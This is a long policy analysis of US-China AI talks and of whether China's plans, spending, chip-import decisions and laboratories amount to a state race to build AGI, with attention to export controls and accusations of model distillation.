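Hart's objection is serious because safety and capability are hard to discuss separately. To explain how it tests a model for hacking, a company may have to reveal which attacks the model can carry out. A delegation that listened and said little would learn a lot. However, former officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Negotiators could make the exchange more even by having both sides share results on the same test at the same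 time, or by starting with models that are already public.

It is hard to tell this early whether China is negotiating in bad faith. A government that wanted only the appearance of cooperation would agree to a dialogue, send officials who couldn't make commitments, and leave the details unsettled. China's conduct in 2026 partly fits this, since the incident channel still has no published rules. But the United States is equally responsible for the missing rules, and China's side in the New York session was led by a vice premier, a much more senior official than it sent to Geneva.

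He Lifeng can make bargains across economic policy, which the foreign ministry can't, but he doesn't run the agencies that regulate AI content, investigate cyberattacks or command the army. Bessent similarly doesn't control the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, and after Shenzhen he had to play down his own remarks about differences with the commerce secretary over chips. Putting AI into the trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention. But it also means that either side can more easily trade AI safety for concessions on tariffs or soybeans, and that trade disputes can disrupt the talks on AI.

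China has cut off such contacts before. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. These precedents are a stronger reason to doubt the AI agreements than their vague wording, because the incident channel would matter most during a crisis, when China has been least willing to talk.

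## Do China's plans set out to overtake the United States?

While Xi asks Washington to cooperate on AI's dangers, his government is carrying out plans to lead the world in the technology. The word "race" covers four different aims that such plans could have:

- leading the world in AI generally, in research, companies and sales;
- spreading AI through the economy and public services;
- ending dependence on foreign chips and software;
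- building AGI before anyone else.

A country could use AI in every factory and still buy its models abroad, or make all its own chips and still be years behind. China's leaders have openly adopted the first three aims, but analysts disagree about whether they have adopted the fourth.

| Document | What it measures | How it refers to rivals | AGI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Size of the AI industry | "Developed countries" | A research topic | World leadership by 2030 |
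| Politburo study session, October 2018 | Nothing | "Global science and technology competition" | Not mentioned | None |
| Politburo economic meeting, April 2023 | Nothing on AI | Not in its line on AI | One clause | None |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Nothing | "Disparities" to face | Not mentioned | None |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Use of AI devices and agents | No mention of competition | Absent from its targets | 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
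| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | No figures in its main chapters on AI | "Fierce international competition" | Something to "explore" | 2030 for the plan as a whole |

### The goal for 2030

Under the State Council's 2017 plan, translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), China would draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The United States held that position in 2017, so China could reach the goal only by overtaking it. The planners admitted that China was behind "developed countries" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

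The plan's numerical targets are for the size of the AI industry, not the intelligence of AI systems. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, or about 21 per cent growth a year over the decade. Companies could meet those targets by selling cameras, robots and translation software. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders then thought of AI mainly as applications, such as surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation.

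The plan worked largely by redirecting money that officials already controlled. According to Singer and Sheehan, governments in China created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan directed this system towards AI. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of America's 38 per cent. The plan can't have caused all of that rise, since it appeared only in July 2017 and much of the money was private. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate says that the state's AI "megaproject" received only about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects.

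Xi restated the ambition at a Politburo study session in October 2018. He called AI a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", according to the official summary in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). He wanted Chinese theorists to be in the "front ranks" and core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He spent much of the speech on uses for AI in industry, medicine, housing and care for the elderly. He set no date for any of these goals.

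The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025. Xi spoke there of what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese words (赢得优势) can also mean "win the advantage", which sounds less like a wish to dominate. Xi told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, and to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

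The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* drew different conclusions. Paul Triolo thought American chip controls had made falling behind look like an existential threat, and summed up the leaders' attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leaders believed China could win through adoption instead of a race to AGI. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary mentioned neither AGI nor large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. All three could be right, because leaders can be determined to beat the United States without making AGI their goal.

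### One clause about general AI

The Politburo had first mentioned general AI two years earlier, in April 2023, according to a report by Jiang and Feng at the time. ChatGPT had appeared five months before. At a meeting on the economy, the leaders said that China should attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* translates a longer passage, in which the statement on AI comes straight after electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids.

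The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and chatbots already fit the second description. State media did not make clear which meaning was intended. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide quotes the state-run Economic Daily, which defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A People's Daily op-ed, cited by ChinaTalk's Skeptic, more modestly distinguished AI for one task from AI for many, and said the second kind was still in its early stages.

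What officials did next is better evidence than the wording. Within weeks, the city of Beijing published measures to promote general AI. It planned to subsidise and pool computing power for developers of large models, supply them with more training data, and pay for research on algorithms, including new routes to general AI. This was a serious attempt to catch up with ChatGPT. The industry ministry also made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. But its projects were far too small to produce anything more advanced than ChatGPT. They were meant to deliver data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

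### What AI Plus counts

AI Plus has the most precise targets. In CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though the targets don't specify 70 per cent of what. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". A later policy for factories, which CSET also translated, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. To meet these targets, officials have to get people to use AI, and a more intelligent model doesn't help them unless people adopt it.

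American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay on China's industrial policy, points out that the State Council's AI Plus plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. This is weak evidence that China isn't competing, since its officials had reason not to provoke Washington. The essay also warns Americans against seeing the plan's emphasis on adoption as settling for second place. Chinese leaders may believe that most of the benefit from AI will go to whoever uses it best. If so, AI Plus could itself be an attempt to overtake the United States, one that doesn't depend on AGI.

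The State Council did not say how much AI Plus would cost, but it asked for more government funding and for investors willing to wait for a return. American Affairs describes how such funding works. A national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, and provinces usually have to add their own money to get a share. Many cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power to train models.

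These subsidies help companies at the frontier, but cities often pay more for practical products. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for an AI product for manufacturing or heavy industry.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), he also compared its language with that of the Trump administration's AI plan. The American goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", while the Chinese goal is to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Both governments see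 a contest, but the American government is more open about wanting to dominate.

Readers disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued" about AI, given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one leading index. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers saw a new confidence in the plan, and that China had pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI and other frontier technologies.

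In the full text, however, that pledge has a narrower purpose. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* translates the phrase as "unconventional measures". The planners promise them for breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, under the heading "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies". AI comes in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. There the planners promise to "strengthen strategic technology deployment", speed up breakthroughs and promote practical uses, but they don't mention unconventional measures. The plan's most urgent language is therefore about independence from foreign suppliers. Better Chinese chips would help carmakers and the army as well as AI developers.

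The planners want China to take "a dominant position" in technology and to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". But in their chapters on AI, they don't repeat the 2017 goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre or set any target for what Chinese models should be able to do. *China's Next Technology Push*, from GMF, an American think tank on transatlantic affairs, concludes that Beijing is giving priority to broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

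The five-year plan mentions general AI only in half a sentence about technologies to encourage. EUCLERA's translation has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese sentence, as reproduced in the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only "explore" (探索), without "actively". The planners also want to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but they list that goal under brain science, not AI.

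Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A participant in the forum discussion argued that it will commit more resources than the 2017 plan did, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend partly on the goals in five-year plans. That argument is fair for five-year plans in general, but it is weaker here because a governor can't easily be marked down for failing to "explore" something. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, notes in DigiChina's forum that the government's 2026 work report did not mention AGI. She concludes that officials consider AGI worth pursuing over several years, but not urgent enough for an annual plan.

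### The case that the state is not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon, and thought current methods were a promising step but would probably fall short of it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted it. They also saw no sign of a large investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. In their account, officials had instead focused on AI adoption, wider access to data and computing power, and reforms that give private companies more freedom.

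ChinaTalk's Skeptic reached the same conclusion from how officials acted. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, its founder Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi, which some observers took as a sign that the state would back his pursuit of AGI. But in the programme it published soon afterwards, Li's government spoke of wider use of large models, and of phones and computers with AI built in. At Xi's meeting with business leaders, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD.

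The Believer's best reply on policy was about Gao Wen, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo in 2018. In February 2025, Gao wrote in the People's Daily that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This shows that someone who had advised Xi was thinking about both stronger AI and rivalry. It doesn't show that Xi agreed, and Xi said nothing about strong AI in his remarks to the Politburo two months later.

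The adoption argument is weaker than the others. In a 2026 article, The Wire China criticised analysts who treat Beijing's focus on using AI for growth as proof that China is "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming. The article said these analysts were unprepared for models as good as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Two companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, built those models, so the models are better evidence about the companies than about the Politburo. The criticism is still sound, because a government can promote adoption and frontier research together. In AI Plus, the State Council also asked for new model designs, more efficient training, better AI chips and faster progress on very large computing clusters.

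### The case that it is

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, by an American think tank, presents the fullest argument for a state drive. It traces a line from the 2017 plan, which included research on "general artificial intelligence mathematical models", through Xi's call in 2018 for scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory, to AI Plus. Along the way, it lists a growing number of institutions and local programmes:

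- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).
- In 2023 Anhui Province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 teams.
- In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation, opened a centre for AGI software.
- In April 2025 Shanghai set out a research programme on "new generation AGI", with separate branches for robots, science and brain-inspired systems.

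Jamestown mainly argues that frontier research and adoption support each other, because adoption brings in money and public support while frontier breakthroughs free China from relying on foreign technology. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat AI Plus, which promotes adoption, as proof that China is indifferent to frontier research.

The argument is less convincing when it relies on documents that don't mention AGI. Jamestown says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", and that AI Plus wrote "AGI-linked targets" into national policy. But those targets count devices and agents in use, and a country could meet them with existing models. Jamestown also treats an industry ministry meeting about "general large models" for factories as evidence that AGI is part of national industrial strategy. If every general-purpose model counted as AGI, however, every government that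 promotes chatbots would be pursuing it. Heide, by contrast, finds that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), by CSET researchers, draws on the work of laboratories rather than on plans. It describes the inland city of Wuhan as a test site for a Chinese approach to AGI. In May 2021 Huawei, a development zone in the city and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform". In November 2022 a group led by Peking University founded a second institute nearby. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and also directs BIGAI.

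The second institute has built what it calls a large-scale social simulator. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society that can hold millions of AI agents. Officials are meant to use it to test policies, monitor people's movements and get early warning of trouble. The developers hope to reach AGI by building values into AI and having it learn by acting in a realistic world. Hannas and colleagues report that the institutes want to extend their work from Wuhan to the rest of China, and that the state's main science funding body included such simulations in its 2025 guide for AGI research.

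An earlier CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), explains why the state would support such projects. It collects statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone can lead to AGI. Zhu compared progress with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Others want to combine language models with robots, or imitate the brain more closely. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, said in 2024 that China should explore several routes to general AI.

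This evidence weakens the argument by ChinaTalk's Skeptic that if anyone in China truly believed AGI was near, they would gather the country's scattered chips into a few huge clusters. That follows only if they expect to reach AGI by building ever larger language models, as many American companies do. A government that preferred Zhu's approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks", might need far fewer chips. The Skeptic replies that many promising approaches in AI research never worked.

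Hannas and colleagues go further and say DeepSeek's success confirmed a race between China and the United States to build AGI, a goal they attribute to China's national government as well as to companies. They cite DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET report on research institutions for this, but neither is a statement of what China's leaders want.

### Does the lack of a crash programme prove anything?

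A crash programme would concentrate money, people and chips under one authority, give them a deadline and put their work ahead of other goals. China's public plans contain nothing like this for AGI. This is evidence that no such programme exists, but its strength depends on how likely the plans would be to mention one.

Many of China's big technology drives set out to overtake the United States. The government needs thousands of local officials, banks and companies to cooperate, and it uses published plans to tell them what to do. The Five-Year Plan calls for a "battle" over chips and unconventional measures to win it, but gives general AI only half a sentence. This suggests that the planners did not want the whole country to mobilise for general AI.

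The silence is much weaker evidence against a small project. A few well-funded laboratories would not need the help of provincial governors, and the leaders could keep their work secret. Xi has praised the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme, much of it secret, that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite, but ChinaTalk found that he had not applied the idea to AGI. The official tone has changed a little since that debate, and a five-year plan now includes general AI, but the published plans still spread resources among many provinces, companies and methods.

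A country can also race without a central project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe that American companies are racing each other to AGI without a Manhattan Project. Chinese companies could do the same with cheap computing power from the state. China would then be in a race that the state wasn't leading, so the companies' money and ambitions need separate examination.

American Affairs offers the explanation that best fits the plans, which is that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach to AI. It lets some companies pursue AGI through language models, pays institutes to try other methods, and sets most of its own targets for adoption. The essay adds that there are new reasons to think party officials take superintelligence seriously. Because the institutes and companies already exist, China could move towards a race faster than a government that had dismissed AGI.

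### Are the AGI institutes a crash programme?

The institutes show that the Chinese government has some interest in AGI, contrary to one version of the sceptical case. The science ministry helped to found BIGAI in 2020, so parts of the state were paying for research on human-level AI two years before ChatGPT was released.

But these institutes lack most features of a crash programme. They belong to at least two separate groups that favour different methods, one around the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the other around BIGAI and the universities in Beijing. Wuhan AI Research, which leads the first group's work in Wuhan, planned for about 200 researchers. Hannas and colleagues report no deadline for either group to produce AGI.

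Wuhan's main AI computing centre is also small by frontier standards. It had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. A single Nvidia H100, the chip that American companies were then using to train their best models, can do about one petaflop of training arithmetic. If the centre measures its capacity in the same way, it was equivalent to some 400 of these chips. The whole city expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent on paper to about 30,000 H100s, but this capacity would be divided among several networks and many users. The centre was serving 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 practical applications. That use of scarce chips suits a programme to modernise local industry better than a government effort to reach AGI as soon as possible.

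The label may exaggerate what the institutes do. Once the Politburo had praised "general artificial intelligence", laboratories and cities had a reason to use the phrase when applying for money. CSET's account relies heavily on the developers' own descriptions, including claims that their systems come closer to human understanding. It gives no independent test of whether the social simulator is making AI more general. The party also has a more immediate reason to value the simulator, which could help it watch crowds and predict unrest even if it never led to AGI.

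## Do spending, chips and laboratories show a race?

In its plans, China promises to lead in AI but doesn't order anyone to build AGI. Money and chips are a better test of urgency than plans. Chinese technology companies are investing heavily and buying most of the computing power they can get. But the Chinese government has kept hundreds of thousands of powerful American chips out of the mainland, even though the US government had approved their sale.

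### What each country spends

The credit rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to invest about $140 billion in data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Six American companies are on course to spend more than $785 billion, 5.6 times as much. For 2027, Moody's expects $165 billion from the Chinese companies and nearly $1 trillion from the American ones.

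Other estimates cover different companies and years. GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* cites figures from the South China Morning Post, and Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* goes back to 2022.

| Estimate | Period | Chinese companies | American companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 2026 | $140 billion | Over $785 billion | 5.6 |
| South China Morning Post | 2026 | $105 billion | Over $700 billion | 6.7 |
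| Aberdeen | Since 2022, without 2026 plans | $67 billion | Over $865 billion | 13 |

Aberdeen's Chinese total for several years is about the same as Moody's figure for 2025 alone, so the two sources must define AI spending differently or count different companies. Aberdeen warns that its figure may be too low, because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms build much of China's computing infrastructure.

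The public money that can be counted is small compared with company spending. The national AI fund's $8.2 billion is about 6 per cent of the $140 billion that Moody's expects the Chinese companies to spend in 2026. Provincial funds and city vouchers for computing provide more, but adding them to company budgets would count some money twice. When a start-up uses a voucher to rent computing from Alibaba, the voucher becomes Alibaba's revenue and may help pay for its next data centre. Even if public support matched the companies' $140 billion, the six American companies would still spend 2.8 times the combined total.

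The comparison also depends on prices, and adjusting for them narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $140 billion goes on buildings, power and wages, which cost half as much in China as in the United States. That $70 billion would buy what $140 billion buys in the United States, and the ratio would fall from 5.6 to 3.7. But export controls make chips more expensive in China. If the other $70 billion bought only as many chips as $35 billion buys in the United States, the ratio would be 4.5.

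### Why a small budget is hard to interpret

Low spending could mean that China is in no hurry. It could also mean that companies can't get the chips or can't afford them, and their accounts contain evidence of both problems.

ByteDance is considering capital spending of up to $70 billion this year, more than double last year's, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). Much of the money would come from the roughly $50 billion profit it made in 2025. Tencent paid 59.3 billion yuan for capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, mostly as advance payments for computing power. The business outlet NextFin News reports that this pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75 per cent in the same quarter while its net profit fell 75 per cent, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances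 mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

Companies that run down their cash like this usually feel some urgency. But some of the increase reflects higher prices. According to GMT Eight, rising memory-chip costs were one reason ByteDance had already raised its budget.

Chinese companies also earn less from AI. The Bamboo Works cites a Goldman Sachs finding that China's big cloud companies get 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, where price wars are fierce and few people pay for chatbots. Relative to revenue, Alibaba's planned capital spending was not so far behind that of its American rivals in an earlier comparison. *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, in The Daily Star, put it at about 15 per cent of revenue, against 21 per cent for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

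These figures are weak evidence of the state's aims. ByteDance is spending its own profits, and nothing in its accounts shows that officials told it to. Decisions about chip imports are better evidence, because the government makes them.

### The chips Beijing kept out

From 15 January 2026, the US government reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use by others. The H200 is an older chip, but it can train advanced models, and Chinese alternatives do not yet match it. If American controls had been the only obstacle, imports should have risen quickly.

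| 2026 | H200 sales to China |
|---|---|
| May | Washington has approved ten buyers; no chips have reportedly arrived |
| July | Chinese officials tell companies they may buy limited numbers for training |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have about 10,000 each |
| Early November | About 600,000 are in storage in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |

In May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* attributed the lack of deliveries to Chinese restrictions on purchases. By August the United States had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing let in about a tenth of that number and wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to help Chinese chipmakers.

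The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received only $4,000 a chip. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another quarter or the stockpile is smaller than the two people said.

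Chinese demand for Nvidia chips was strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

### Would a government in a hurry do this?

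Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). That choice means less computing power now in return for independence later. Whether it makes sense depends on when officials expect the most important advances in AI to come.

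Graylin and colleagues cite projections made in the US Congress that China will be able to make a chip as good as the H200 in 2028. Chinese contacts told them that China was about five years from making its own versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Refusing imported chips until 2028 would protect Chinese chipmakers but give up two years of training on those chips. A government that expected AGI in 2028 would gain little from this, while one that expected it in the late 2030s, or not at all, could easily accept the delay. The refusals therefore suggest that China's leaders either expect a long contest or don't think AGI will decide it.

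There are other explanations. Beijing might not want to depend on Nvidia, and the company's unexplained halt in November shows why. Officials were also willing to let companies have some H200s for training, but wanted Chinese processors to do more of the *inference* (running finished models). A government indifferent to frontier models would have had no reason to make that distinction. But the total for training was to be under 200,000 chips, divided among competing companies, while single American clusters contain hundreds of thousands.

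The best objection is that refusing H200s may have cost the leading laboratories little, because they were already using better chips abroad.

### Training in other people's data centres

Engineers at the World AI Conference in July told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One described them as "less than H100", referring to a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by linking chips together, and unveiled a system of 8,192 at the conference. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time. According to Graylin, companies in China therefore still train frontier models mostly on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware (the generation after the H200), which they access through partners abroad.

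Washington bans Blackwell exports to China, but its rules on Chinese companies overseas were less clear. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. A dispute followed over whether Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad had needed licences all along (BIS, 2026). The guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop their existing work.

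The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further. BIS (2026) said it would stop companies from getting round the chip controls by using computers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.
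- "Significant" means a total processing score above 12 million, which is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.
- Data centres that already serve such customers at this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

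The threshold is far too low for frontier training. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now release it in the first three months of 2027 or later. Both reports rely on unnamed people whom Reuters interviewed, and the delays are forecasts, so the real ones could be shorter.

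This dependence supports the view that chip controls, more than a lack of ambition, have held Chinese laboratories back. It also weakens the case that the state is leading a race. A government that expected one of these training runs to produce a decisive strategic advantage would probably want it done at home, on H200s if necessary, rather than in a rented foreign data centre that Washington could cut off.

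The new rule makes the chips in Hong Kong a better test of whether Beijing is racing. While companies could use Blackwells abroad, Beijing gave up fairly little by keeping out H200s. If it still refuses them once the overseas route has closed, it will give up much more. If it quickly lets in hundreds of thousands and gives them to one or two laboratories, the case that it is racing will be much stronger.

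### What the founders want

Brookings observes that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, with two prominent exceptions, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. DeepSeek's actions are consistent with Liang's words. Graylin reports that the company has no conventional business model and is moving towards models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it considers this necessary for AGI.

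DeepSeek is also the company where a founder's ambition is most likely to be linked to the state. It is now partly state-owned, and Graylin writes that its valuation depends partly on investors expecting government support. The state's stake gives officials a way to pursue AGI through the company, but it doesn't show that they are doing so, because governments also buy shares in national champions to keep control of them or to share in the profits.

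Wu's AGI goal comes with a large budget. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. In May 2026 Wu said that nearly all of the company's server cards were in use and that it might spend more, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would want new servers when the old ones are full whether or not AGI was near. Announcing an AGI goal also helps a company recruit researchers and impress investors, so the announcement is weak evidence of its intentions unless the company gives something up to pursue the goal.

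Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. His company's plan for a 3-trillion-parameter model still shows that it wants to compete at the frontier.

According to Graylin, most Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Although this definition leaves out consciousness and godlike powers, a system that could do most human work would transform any economy and army. A company that aims for it is therefore not necessarily less ambitious than an American rival.

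### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates in 2026 put Chinese models between a few months and nine months behind American ones. The usual estimate in Silicon Valley is that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind. CSIS wrote in May that the American lead was "mere months", but gave no calculation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and limits on copying. That is a forecast of a wider gap, so it doesn't contradict the lower estimates.

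The usual measure of the gap is the number of months between an American model first reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The result depends heavily on which models are compared. Brookings says that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks for AI agents. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, so the gap is less than four months if measured from the release of GPT-5, but two weeks if measured from the release of Gemini 3.

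The choice of test also affects the measured gap, as GLM-5.3's uneven results on hacking tests showed. Release dates can mislead too, because a company may wait months to release a finished model. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones, the true gap is wider than public scores suggest.

A short lag is compatible with both a race and a strategy of following closely. A follower can see which methods worked for the leader and avoid spending money on those that failed. It may also be able to learn directly from the leader's models, as American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing.

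### Accusations of copying

In *distillation*, developers send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation attacks", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported attacks. CSIS notes that the American government has made similar accusations against China. The companies can see suspicious traffic on their own systems that outsiders can't, but they compete with the laboratories they accuse and gain if Washington restricts those laboratories.

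Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes it easier to inherit the other model's skills than to surpass them. Brookings accepts that distillation may help explain how Chinese companies get so close with less computing power, but thinks it is probably only part of the reason. It argues that distillation has limits, and that Chinese laboratories publish technical reports with real innovations that American AI leaders have recognised.

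American companies have since made copying harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers under pressure from both Washington and their American competitors. A long slowdown would suggest that Chinese companies had depended heavily on foreign chips, foreign models or both. It would be hard to tell which mattered more, because restrictions on both tightened at almost the same time.

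Distillation is weak evidence that the Chinese state aims to overtake the United States, because a start-up that is short of chips has strong commercial reasons to copy a better model. Evidence that officials had ordered or paid for the copying would be much stronger.

### How officials steer the companies

The government does intervene in AI companies in other ways. It decides how many foreign chips they may import and encourages them to buy Chinese ones. GMT Eight reports that ByteDance is spending more of its budget on domestic chips to reduce geopolitical risk. In 2025 officials reportedly advised some leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States.

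Ownership is another form of influence. Graylin found that both central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups. Founders who plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a company that is partly state-owned. Beijing is also reluctant to let leading companies list on foreign stock exchanges, which leaves them fewer ways to raise money. This reluctance suggests that the government has aims besides making its companies grow as fast as possible.

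Local governments offer office space, some computing power and, most valuably, access to senior officials. According to Graylin, the central government judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor can do well on all four measures even if nobody in the city develops a frontier model.

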